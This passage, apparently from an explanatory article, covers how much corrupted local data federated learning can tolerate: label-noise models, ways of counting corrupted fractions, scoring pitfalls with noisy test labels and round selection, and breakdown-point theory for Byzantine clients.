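# How Much Corrupted Local Data Distributed Training Can Tolerate, and How This Is Measured

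## What counts as corrupted local data, and which fraction is being counted?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples, and a central server merges the copies into a global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind mobile phones, which hold a lot of text and photos that are useful for training but too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), distinguishes systems of phones, which may have billions of clients, from collaborations of 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals that cannot pool their records.

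Most of this training is supervised, meaning that the model learns from examples to predict a label, such as "cat", from an input, such as a photograph. Labels can be wrong and inputs can be damaged, by accident or on purpose, so researchers ask how large a share of bad data the training can tolerate before the global model becomes noticeably worse. The percentages in different papers often can't be compared, because the papers differ in what they count as bad data and in what they take the percentage of.

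### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats a cycle called a round. Typical phone applications use 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to Avent and colleagues. Each round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a set $S$ of clients from those available. A phone may be available only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters.
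3. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples. It repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error on those examples, usually passing through its data several times, and ends with a local model $w_t^k$.
4. The clients send their local models to the server.
5. The server averages the local models, weighting each by the client's number of examples, and starts the next round from the result:

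$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S}\frac{n_k}{n_S}\,w_t^k,\qquad n_S=\sum_{k\in S}n_k .$$

The fraction of clients with bad data can differ from those clients' share of the weight in the average. Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 800 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If only the third client's data are bad, one third of the clients have bad data, but four fifths of the weight is on bad data.

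The server receives model parameters but, by design, no images or labels, so engineers cannot find bad data by inspecting it. Avent and colleagues give the example of a software bug that inverts the pixels of the images on a device. An engineer who could view the images would notice at once, but the server cannot detect the bug directly. Many systems also hide the individual local models through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot identify which client sent an unusual update.

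Indirect evidence of corruption is still available. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2025) had each client report the size of its gradients (the corrections that training makes to the parameters) in the first round. In their tests, these sizes separated clients with damaged images from those with intact ones.

### Data that differ without being wrong

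Data differ from client to client. For example, one hospital may treat mostly skin cancer and another mostly fractures, or one person may write a hundred messages a day and another only two. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). They may be entirely correct, but training on them produces local models that differ from one another. If the server receives only the models' parameters, these differences can resemble the effects of corruption.

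Real federated datasets are hard to obtain, so researchers usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients had examples of only two digits.

The other common method draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to divide CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. They drew a separate mix of classes for each client and then chose 500 images to fill it. The skew depends on a concentration parameter, usually written α. Every client approaches the same mix as α grows,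 and each holds a single class as α approaches zero.

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a separate Dirichlet draw for each class determines what share of that class's images goes to each client. Here too, a smaller parameter means more skew, but the clients also end up with different amounts of data, so 20% of the clients may not hold 20% of the examples.

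The value of α does not travel well between papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, while Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedRG*, use 0.1 for a strongly skewed setting. The formulas differ as well. In *Rethinking LoRA* each class receives the parameter α, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.5, two images picked at random from the same client belong to the same class 25% of the time under the first formula and 70% of the time under the second. (With no skew at all the figure is 10%.)

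Skew alone can greatly reduce accuracy. With no corrupted labels and only 5 of the 100 clients taking part in each round, Hsu and colleagues saw the accuracy of federated averaging fall to around 35% as the split became more extreme, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled data. An experiment that adds wrong labels to a skewed split therefore needs a clean run on the same split for comparison; otherwise the damage from skew is counted as damage from the wrong labels.

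### Wrong labels

Researchers describe label noise with a transition matrix. Its entry $T(j\mid c)$ is the probability that an example of true class $c$ is labeled $j$. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The table shows the two standard patterns for three classes, with 40% of the labels wrong in both.

| True class | Symmetric: cat | Symmetric: dog | Symmetric: horse | Pair-flip: cat | Pair-flip: dog | Pair-flip: horse |
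|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| horse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The effect of label noise depends on its pattern as well as its rate. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, while pair-flip noise gives all the mislabeled examples of a class the same wrong label. At the same rate, pair-flip noise leaves a weaker signal. Among the cat pictures, "cat" stays the most frequent label under pair-flip noise only while fewer than half the labels are wrong. Under symmetric noise with $C$ classes, it stays the most frequent until the rate reaches $(C-1)/C$, which is 90% for ten classes.

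*A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of wrong classes that a true class can turn into, from one (pair-flip) to all the others (symmetric), and gives each client its own matrix $T_k(j\mid c)$. Pooling the clients hides the differences in their error patterns. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, 9 of the 20 clients mislabeled each class as only one other class, but across all clients, the most common wrong label for a class made up on average only a third of that class's errors.

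Skewed data can also limit how much label noise a client has. Wen and colleagues test "localised" noise, in which a client's wrong labels can only come from the classes that client holds. If a client holds two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, so symmetric noise becomes pair-flip noise. A client with one class can have no wrong labels, whatever noise rate the experimenter sets.

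A transition matrix assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the class. With example-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the individual input. For example, annotators mislabel a blurred photo of a cat at dusk more often than a photo of a cat in sunlight. A matrix can still record the average error rates, but not which examples are likely to be mislabeled.

Human annotation is an obvious source of such errors. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by paid online workers, and 40.2% of the labels in its worst version are wrong, according to *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods under label noise. Peng and colleagues trained a model on half of every client's data and had it predict the labels of the other half. It reproduced 4.9% of the unseen wrong labels under artificial noise and 13.0% on CIFAR-10N, so human mistakes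 follow patterns that a model can learn from other examples. But this result does not isolate example-dependent noise. When they made all clients favour the same confusions between classes, the figure for artificial noise rose to 11.2%, which suggests that shared class confusions could explain most of the difference.

### Damaged inputs, poisoned data and Byzantine clients

Inputs can be corrupted even when their labels are correct. Li, Funk and colleagues blurred images and altered their contrast, and in other tests replaced whole images with black patches, random noise or computer-generated patterns while keeping the original labels. They separately set how many clients have damaged data, what share of each such client's images is damaged, and how severe the damage is. Label noise has no equivalent of severity, since a label is either right or wrong. The line between corruption and heterogeneity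 is partly a convention. Li, Diao and colleagues add random noise of differing strength to the images of different clients, but treat this as a natural difference between cameras or users, so no client counts as corrupted.

In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts a client's training data, but the client otherwise follows the training procedure. The attacker may want the global model to fail generally or to make one particular mistake. Avent and colleagues give the example of adding a small visual mark to pictures of green cars so that the model learns to label anything with the mark as a bird. Accuracy on ordinary pictures can stay high.

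A Byzantine client doesn't have even that restriction and can send the server any numbers, whether or not training produced them. It can also choose them after studying the global model. The name comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault is one that can produce arbitrary output.

A poisoner could choose the same data that another client has mislabelled or damaged by accident, and so produce the same local model. A Byzantine client could simply send any model that a poisoner can produce. Avent and colleagues therefore treat data poisoning as a special case of manipulated updates, and accidental noise as a mild form of both. A guarantee against a given fraction of Byzantine clients also covers the same fraction of poisoners or of clients with accidental errors. Tolerating a weaker kind of corruption does not imply tolerating a stronger one, so a system that withstands 30% of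 clients with flipped labels may fail against far fewer Byzantine clients.

Avent and colleagues point out that many more clients may be able to poison their data than to manipulate their updates, particularly when the clients are phones. A guarantee that holds only for a small number of Byzantine clients could therefore fail to cover all the clients that poison their data, even though data poisoning is the weaker attack.

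### Three quantities under one name

"The fraction of corrupted data" can refer to any of the following:

- the corrupted-client fraction, the share of clients with bad data or bad updates, however many bad examples each holds;
- the noise rate inside a client, written $\rho_k$ for client $k$;
- the overall noise rate, the share of wrong labels among all examples of all clients.

The overall rate is the average of the clients' rates, weighted by their amounts of data:

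$$\bar\rho=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\rho_k .$$

If a fraction $f$ of equal-sized clients have noise rate $\rho$ and the rest are clean, this reduces to $f\rho$.

Suppose 100 clients hold 1,000 examples each. If 20 of them have 50% wrong labels, 10,000 of the 100,000 labels are wrong, or 10% overall. The overall rate is also 10% if every client has 10% wrong labels. The two cases are very different for the server. In the first, 80 of the 100 local models come from clean data, so a rule that discards outliers has a clean majority to work with. In the second, no client is clean, though none is heavily corrupted. Theory usually counts corrupted clients, not wrong labels. The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted clients at or above which no useful guarantee on the error is possible. A theorem that covers up to 30% bad clients applies to the first case but not the second.

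The simple product no longer holds when clients have different amounts of data. If the same 20 clients each hold four times as much data as each of the others, they hold half of all examples and the overall noise rate is 25%. Federated averaging then gives them half the weight, although the corrupted-client fraction is still 20%. The noise rate has no meaning for Byzantine clients, because they can do harm without any data.

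When the server selects clients at random each round, the corrupted fraction of the whole population can understate the fraction in the worst rounds. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and the server draws 10 per round. It draws 2 corrupted clients on average, but in about one round in forty, or about three times in a 120-round training run, at least half of the selected clients are corrupted.

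*OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a study of eye scans, first designates each client as clean or noisy, then gives the noisy ones symmetric noise rates from 30% to 90%. *FedSIR* (2026) also varies the number of clean clients separately from the noise rate. In one of its settings, with seven clean clients, federated averaging scored 57.4% at a noise rate of 30% and 53.1% at 90%. These rates apply only to the noisy clients. The seven clean clients supplied correct labels throughout, so the result does not show that federated averaging tolerates 90% corruption overall.

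Another common design raises the noise rate in equal steps from one client to the next. Jiang and colleagues write "0.0–0.4" for rates that rise from zero at the first client to 40% at the last. If all clients hold the same amount of data, the overall noise rate is the midpoint of the range, which is 20% for "0.0–0.4" and 40% for "0.0–0.8". In both cases every client except the first has some corrupted data, so the fraction of corrupted clients is close to 100%.

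The definition of symmetric noise hides one more conversion. Wen and colleagues replace a selected label with one of the other classes, so 40% noise means 40% wrong labels. Some researchers instead redraw the label from all classes, the true one included, and a redrawn label is then right by luck once in $C$ times. With a nominal rate $\eta$, the share of wrong labels is

$$\rho=\eta\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right).$$

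If replacement labels are drawn uniformly from all classes, including the true one, a nominal 40% gives 36% wrong labels for ten classes. For a hundred classes it gives 39.6%, and for two classes the nominal figure is twice the real one. Jiang and colleagues describe a label as flipping into "all possible classes", which may or may not include the true class. If it does, their "0.0–0.4" on CIFAR-10 means 18% wrong labels overall.

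The table converts four set-ups to a common footing; the last two rows assume clients of equal size.

| Set-up | Clients with bad data | Bad examples inside those clients | Bad examples over all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, artificial noise | 20 of 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Wen and colleagues, one matrix for all clients | 10 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Jiang and colleagues, symmetric "0.0–0.4", ten classes | 99 of 100 | rising to 40% | 20%, or 18% if the true class can be redrawn |
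| Li, Funk and colleagues, test of gradient sizes | 5 of 20 | 100% (damaged images) | 25% |

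## How is tolerance scored, and why does the test set have to be clean?

Researchers measure tolerance by training the same system several times with increasing amounts of bad data and scoring each global model on test examples that no client trained on. The fraction of bad data they report as tolerable depends partly on how they interpret the scores. Wrong labels in the test set can make that fraction look larger or smaller than it is.

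### From accuracy to a tolerance threshold

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of the $N$ test examples for which the predicted class $\hat y_i$ equals the label $y_i$:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=y_i].$$

Accuracy can look respectable even if a model ignores the rare classes. Peng and colleagues ran one of their tests on brain scans with five types of bleeding, and 42% of the training images show the same type. If the test images have a similar mix, a model that always predicts that type is about 42% accurate.

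Scores that treat the classes separately expose such a model. For a class $c$, recall $R_c$ is the share of its examples that the model recognises, and precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's "$c$" answers that are right. The F1 score combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average over all $C$ classes:

$$F_{1,c}=\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c},\qquad \text{macro }F_1=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}F_{1,c}.$$

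The model that always gives the same answer has a macro recall of 20% and a macro F1 of about 12%. FedBeat, a real method, largely collapsed onto single classes in the brain-scan test and scored 21.5% in macro recall and 6.9% in macro F1. When all classes in a test set are the same size, as in CIFAR-10, accuracy equals macro recall. Any average can still hide a model's failure on a single class or client.

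Let $A(f)$ be the score when a fraction $f$ of the data or clients is corrupted. The loss is the difference from a run without corruption, on the same split and with the same settings:

$$L(f)=A(0)-A(f).$$

Some researchers divide it by $A(0)$, so a fall from 80% to 72% may appear as 8 points or as 10%. Plotting $A(f)$ against $f$ gives a degradation curve. To get a single number from the curve, one fixes a margin $m$ and takes the largest tested fraction up to which the loss never exceeds it:

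$$f^*(m)=\max\{f : L(f')\le m \text{ for every tested } f'\le f\}.$$

This tolerance threshold can only be interpreted alongside its margin, the largest drop in accuracy that counts as acceptable. Suppose accuracy is 90% after training on clean data and 89%, 86%, 80% and 65% when 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels are wrong. The system tolerates 10% wrong labels if the margin is 1 point, 20% if it is 5 points and 30% if it is 10 points.

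Which of two systems tolerates more noise can even depend on the score an application requires. In one CIFAR-10 test, Jiang and colleagues compared federated averaging with a rule that takes the median of each parameter over the clients' models. When the clients' noise rates ranged from 0 to 40%, federated averaging had an F1 score of 73.4% and the median 70.5%. When they ranged from 0 to 80%, the scores were 54.2% and 56.0%. Only federated averaging would therefore meet a requirement of 71% in the lower range, while only the median would meet one of 55% in the higher range. The benchmark's tables for artificial noise contain no run with clean labels, so they show only the further loss from the lower range to the higher, not the loss from clean training.

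A method can also lose little because it scored low to begin with, so losses should be reported alongside absolute scores. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes, FedLSR, a method designed for noisy labels, lost less than half a point between the same two ranges, falling from 4.5% to 4.1%. Federated averaging lost almost 13 points, falling from 40.1% to 27.2%, but still scored much higher than FedLSR.

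The margin also has to be larger than the random variation between runs. Peng and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation was 0.5 points for federated averaging but 6.6 points for FedCorr, another method for noisy labels, so a 1-point margin would mean little for FedCorr. All three runs used the same division of the data and the same wrong labels, so these figures leave out any variation that a new draw of either could add. The test set also adds some uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.4 points for 10,000 images and an accuracy of 75%.

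### What wrong test labels do to a score

Suppose symmetric noise makes a share $e$ of the test labels wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. A model of true accuracy $a$ then scores in two ways. It gets credit for a right answer when the label is right, and for a wrong answer when the label happens to be wrong in the same way:

$$s=a(1-e)+(1-a)\frac{e}{C-1}.$$

With $a=0.9$, $e=0.4$ and ten classes, the score is $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4/9\approx0.544$. A model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 54% of the time, and a perfect model would score 60%. An error rate of 40% is realistic for unchecked labels. The worst version of CIFAR-10N has that rate, and so does Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos labelled from the surrounding text on shopping sites.

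The same formula can be written as a straight line in $a$:

$$s=\frac{e}{C-1}+a\left(1-\frac{eC}{C-1}\right).$$

With independent symmetric label errors, a better model still gets a higher score on average as long as the bracket is positive, which for ten classes means an error rate below 90%. The errors do shrink the gaps between models' scores. In the example, the bracket is 5/9, so the gaps shrink to 5/9 of their true size on average.

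This can distort a tolerance threshold in both directions. If every run uses the same test set with 40% wrong labels, a true accuracy loss of 9 points is measured as 5 points, so the system passes a 5-point margin that it should fail. If each client instead sets aside part of its own data for testing, the test labels get worse along with the training labels. A model that still had 90% true accuracy after training on 40% wrong labels would then appear to have dropped to 54%.

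Shrunken distances are also harder to measure. Estimating the true accuracy in the example to the same precision takes about nine times as many test images as it would with clean labels.

Systematic errors are worse, because they can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and every cat is labelled "dog" in both the training and test data. A model that has learned this error classifies cats as dogs and gets everything else right, so it scores 100%. A second model classifies everything correctly, including cats, perhaps because it also had trusted data, and scores 90%. With clean test labels, the first model would score 90% and the second 100%. A test set with the same errors as the training data therefore gives lower scores to methods that keep the model from learning those errors, which is what methods for corrupted data are meant to do.

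Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found this reversal among 34 published models for ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking over the whole test set. But on just the images that had a wrong label and a clear right one, it moved NASNet, a large model, from first place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last place to first.

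These images made up 2.9% of the test set after unclear cases were removed. To imitate noisier data, the researchers raised that share by removing correctly labelled images at random. At 9%, ResNet-18 became more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The larger models still looked better on the original labels, which are normally the only ones a user has.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations. Large models may learn the annotators' habitual mistakes more readily, or designers may have favoured architectures that did well on the original test labels. The study does not distinguish between the two. The selection of images may also have influenced the result. The study flagged labels as suspicious when a ResNet-50's predictions differed from them, which probably favours models of the same family when they are scored on the corrected labels.

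### How clean are the standard test sets?

Northcutt and colleagues audited the test data of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm first flagged labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions. For most datasets, five paid online workers then checked every flagged example, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. The table gives five of the results. Its last column shows the number of examples for which most workers agreed on one other label.

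| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Error rate | With a clear other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% | 173 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |

The average over all ten datasets was 3.3%, and QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, had the highest rate at about 10%. The rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, experts also checked a thousand images that the algorithm had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels, which puts the total near 20%. Most of these problems were ambiguities, since both the given label and another one fitted in 9.1% of the unflagged images. The other label was clearly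 the right one in only 3.2%.

Later audits confirm that the error rate depends heavily on which classes are checked and what counts as an error. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports on 13,450 ImageNet images, mostly of wild animals, that were checked with ecologists. Overall, 12% of the labels were wrong, but in some classes more than 90% were.

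Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, combined several image-and-language models with existing label-checking tools to build a consensus on what each picture shows. On the first 100 images of each test set, the original labels scored 99.1% for MNIST, 97.5% for CIFAR-10, 85.6% for CIFAR-100 and 56.9% for ImageNet. These figures are not comparable with the 2021 error rates because Pang and colleagues also count missing labels, as when a picture labelled "forest" shows a man and a boy, which have their own classes.

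In CIFAR-10, half a percent of the test labels are wrong, which is too few to matter when measuring accuracy losses of several points. In CIFAR-100, an error rate of 5.85% would have a modest effect if the errors were independent, shrinking a 10-point gap to about 9.4 points. But the audit's human checks suggest that the errors in common test sets are mostly systematic, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the effect of systematic errors is small.

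### Testing without clean labels

Experimenters can have clean test labels because they add the noise themselves or because someone has already checked the data. Clothing1M, for example, comes with 10,000 correctly labelled images. A hospital network or a phone company usually has no clean test labels. Jiang and colleagues call the clean test set in their own benchmark "an ideal assumption" and suggest that a server could pay for a small curated set, or that clients could evaluate one another's local models. Clients could also hold back some of their labels from training and use them for testing.

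A small curated test set at the server gives a direct but coarse estimate of accuracy. With 500 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.9 points, which is too large to resolve a margin of 1 or 2 points. The images also have to resemble the clients' data, which the server cannot see. In *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*, Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) criticize two earlier methods for requiring a public dataset at the server, because such a dataset may not exist.

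A public dataset can match the clients' data loosely if it is used only to choose training settings, such as the learning rate. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, tried 16 combinations of settings on public data, then trained once on the clients' data with the best one. When the two datasets posed a similar task, this worked about as well as choosing the settings on the clients' own data. When they were badly matched, the result could be worse than choosing settings at random. This method shows which settings to prefer, but it doesn't measure how accurate the finished model is on the clients' data.

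The same experiments show that scores from clients are unreliable even when every label is right. Kuo and colleagues again chose among 16 combinations of settings, this time by scoring each resulting model on a random subset of clients. Using small subsets instead of all clients raised the median error of the chosen models by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on three other datasets. About 100 clients gave nearly the same result as all of them, but for CIFAR-10 that was the entire pool of test clients.

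Skewed data make the problem worse. A model that labels every picture "ship" makes no errors for a client whose pictures all show ships. In the CIFAR-10 tests, some settings produced models with no errors at a few clients but poor accuracy overall. When the simulation made clients more likely to report if the model did well on their data, and only a few reported, the chosen model's error reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

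Privacy protection adds further noise. If clients may not reveal their individual results, the server can add random noise to the average accuracy before using it. In the scheme that Kuo and colleagues tested for random search, the typical size of this noise is

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon\,|S|},$$

where $M$ is the number of evaluations, $|S|$ the number of clients asked, and $\varepsilon$ the privacy budget, with smaller values giving stronger protection. For 16 evaluations, 100 clients and $\varepsilon=1$ this comes to 0.16, or 16 percentage points of accuracy. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 160 points, more than the whole range of possible scores, and the search often failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 100 clients.

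Noise of this kind can also change which method appears best. Kuo and colleagues compared random search with three more elaborate tuning methods. On each dataset, the method that did best under noise-free evaluation did worst when only 1% of the clients reported and privacy noise was present. These methods drop weak candidates early, so they rely on many quick evaluations.

Wrong labels also distort the scores. By the formula above, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 90% at a client with clean labels and 54% at a client with 40% wrong labels. Scores from different clients are therefore not comparable, and a low score may be due to the client's labels rather than the model. If every model goes to the same clients and the label errors are independent and symmetric, the better model should still score higher. But if many clients' labels contain the same mistake, those clients will give higher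 scores to the model that has learned it. A Byzantine client can also make up its scores.

**Held-out noisy labels.** Clients can keep some of their labelled examples out of training and use them as they are. Peng and colleagues fitted all the adjustable quantities of their method, FedSO, in this way and never used test labels for the purpose. Part of their procedure takes account of each client's habits. It does not ask whether the prediction equals the label, but how probable the label is, given the predicted class probabilities $p(c\mid x)$ and the client's estimated transition matrix $T_k$:

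$$\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,T_k(\tilde y\mid c),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the label that the client wrote. If a client often writes "cat" under pictures of dogs, the label "cat" is only weak evidence against a model that predicts "dog". The approach still depends on a good estimate of the matrix, and the client has to derive that estimate from the same noisy labels.

A model should be scored on held-out labels because it can memorise the ones used in training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained non-federated image models on the worst version of CIFAR-10N. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the sampled training labels, almost exactly the labels' true error rate of 39.4%. After forty passes they differed from only 0.6%, which would make both the data and the model look nearly perfect.

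Li, Fan and colleagues propose a way to estimate the error rate even then. For each training example, they compute the gradient and scale it so that only its pattern over the parameters remains. This removes the effect of memorisation, which makes the gradient small even when the label is wrong. The gradient pattern for a cat labelled "dog" still differs from that for most dogs. They then give the example the label of the other class whose average pattern is most similar, and flag the original label if the new one fits better.

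After forty passes, the test flagged 28.9% of labels, compared with a true rate of 39.4%. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it flagged 19.2%, compared with a true rate of 41.3%. The test mostly misses confusions between similar classes, so its result is a lower bound. In a federated system, clients could run the test locally and report $2C+4$ numbers per example, where $C$ is the number of classes (24 numbers for ten classes), plus a few totals for each class.

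An estimated error rate makes it possible to correct a score by solving the earlier formula for $a$:

$$a=\frac{s-e/(C-1)}{1-eC/(C-1)}.$$

Suppose a model scores 55% on held-out labels with ten classes, and the label errors are independent and symmetric. If 39.4% of the labels are wrong, the model's true accuracy is 90%. With the lower bound of 28.9%, the formula gives only 76%, so underestimating the label errors also underestimates the model's accuracy. Human errors aren't independent and symmetric, so the corrected score is only a rough guide.

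### The best round or the last ten

Researchers also have to choose which round's global model to score. Some report the highest test score the run reached, while others average the test scores from the last rounds of a fixed schedule.

The highest score is too favourable, partly because accuracy fluctuates from round to round and picking the maximum favours rounds that got lucky. If the scores of 40 rounds varied independently around the same level, the highest would be on average about 2.2 standard deviations above that level. Scores of neighbouring rounds are correlated, so the real effect is usually smaller.

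The other reason is specific to noisy labels. A network often learns the general pattern first and memorises the wrong labels later, so its accuracy on clean data peaks and then declines. Choosing the peak afterwards requires clean test labels, so a user who has none does not know when to stop training.

Peng and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing the best ten consecutive rounds of each run with the last ten. Using ten rounds largely removes the luck of single rounds, so the difference mainly reflects the decline. The table shows four methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. All except federated averaging are designed for noisy labels.

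| Method | Best ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 80.3% | 72.8% | 7.5 points |
| FedEFC | 78.1% | 66.1% | 12.0 points |
| FedRG | 85.8% | 83.7% | 2.1 points |
| FedSO | 88.0% | 87.8% | 0.2 points |

Federated averaging would meet a 75% requirement if scored on its best rounds, but not if scored on its last. FedSO leads it by 15.1 points at the end of training, but by only 7.7 points when each method is scored on its best window. Reporting the best rounds therefore makes ordinary training look more tolerant of wrong labels and makes a method that prevents memorisation look less beneficial.

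Stopping training at a different round can change which method scores higher. In one variant of FedSO, each label's reliability was estimated by a model that had trained on that label. On CIFAR-100, this variant scored 66.38% at round 100, slightly above standard FedSO at 66.09%. By round 250, the end of the run, the variant had fallen to 63.30% and standard FedSO had risen to 68.03%.

Jiang and colleagues saw the early peak when all clients had the same noise rate and a similar mix of classes, but did not see it consistently when noise rates differed between clients. The advantage of reporting the best round therefore varies between experiments, and no fixed adjustment can correct for it.

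Their benchmark averages test accuracy over the last ten rounds for most datasets, but reports each run's best test accuracy for Clothing1M. On that dataset, all 19 methods score between 67.3% and 71.8%. That 4.5-point spread is smaller than the gain federated averaging got in the CIFAR-10 comparison from the choice of rounds alone. The Clothing1M runs lasted only 40 rounds and started from a pretrained model, so their accuracy may have declined less, but the published scores don't show whether it did.

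The same selection effect can be less visible, as when a method trains two networks side by side. For three such methods, Jiang and colleagues report whichever network has the better F1 score on the clean test set. In their text-classification test, the two networks differed by about 10% to 20%. For a similar method, Peng and colleagues decided in advance to report the first network.

Averaging accuracy over the last ten rounds avoids this selection, but the score then depends on how many rounds the training lasts. When accuracy is falling, more rounds give a lower score. Jiang and colleagues trained image models for 120 rounds in most tests, while Peng and colleagues trained theirs for 200 to 300 on the CIFAR datasets. A user could stop earlier by tracking accuracy on held-out data with noisy labels. An experiment can imitate this by using those data to choose the round and using the clean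 test set only once, for the final score.

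## What fraction of bad clients does theory allow?

A theorem can cover every corruption of a given kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, while an experiment covers only the corruption that the experimenters tried. The best-known limit is that no method can guarantee a useful model when half of the clients are Byzantine. This limit falls below one half when honest clients hold different data, and it can rise above that when the bad clients' only fault is wrong labels.

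### The mean, the median and the limit of one half

The breakdown point, a concept from classical statistics, is the smallest share of $n$ values that someone must replace to push an estimate beyond any bound. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* restates this definition, which Donoho and Huber gave in 1983. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather trace the concept to Hampel's work from 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

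Suppose five clients report the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10.4 and their median is 10. If the last client reports 1,000 instead of 12, the mean rises to 208, while the median stays at 10. Because a bad client can send any number, a single one can move the mean arbitrarily far, but it takes three of the five to do the same to the median.

By the older definition, an estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted values that can break it. For $n$ values, this is $1/n$ for the mean and $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, or about one half, for the median. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, instead uses the largest share that the estimator survives, which is 0 for the mean and slightly less than one half for the median. With ten values, the median's breakdown point is 50% by the older definition and 40% by Loh's, although both describe the same behaviour.

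An estimate that has not broken down can still be inaccurate. If two bad clients replace the 9 and one of the 10s with huge numbers, the median rises to 12, the largest honest value. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it doesn't account for how the data are distributed. A server that always returns zero, whatever the clients send, never breaks down. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* to explain why robustness means little without accuracy.

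No rule that follows the clients' values can tolerate more bad clients than the median can. Suppose five of ten clients send 0 and the other five send 1,000. Either group could be the honest one. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns the same answer, and in at least one case that answer is 500 or more away from the honest value. The attackers could have sent any number instead of 1,000, so the possible error has no limit. To tell which group is honest, the server would need independent information, such as a trusted dataset of its own. More training rounds would not help.

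### Why different data lower the limit

In training, the clients send gradients instead of single values. A client's loss measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits its data, and the gradient describes how that loss changes with the parameters. If all honest clients had the same data, any gradient that differed from theirs would stand out, but this check fails when their data are heterogeneous, because their own gradients then differ from each other.

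A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how much honest clients may differ. Earlier theory assumed that the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean stays below a constant $G^2$ for every possible model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this assumption fails even in least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks. In their example, there are two clients and one parameter $\theta$, and one client's gradient is $\theta$ while the other's is always 0. The average squared distance from the mean is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ grows.

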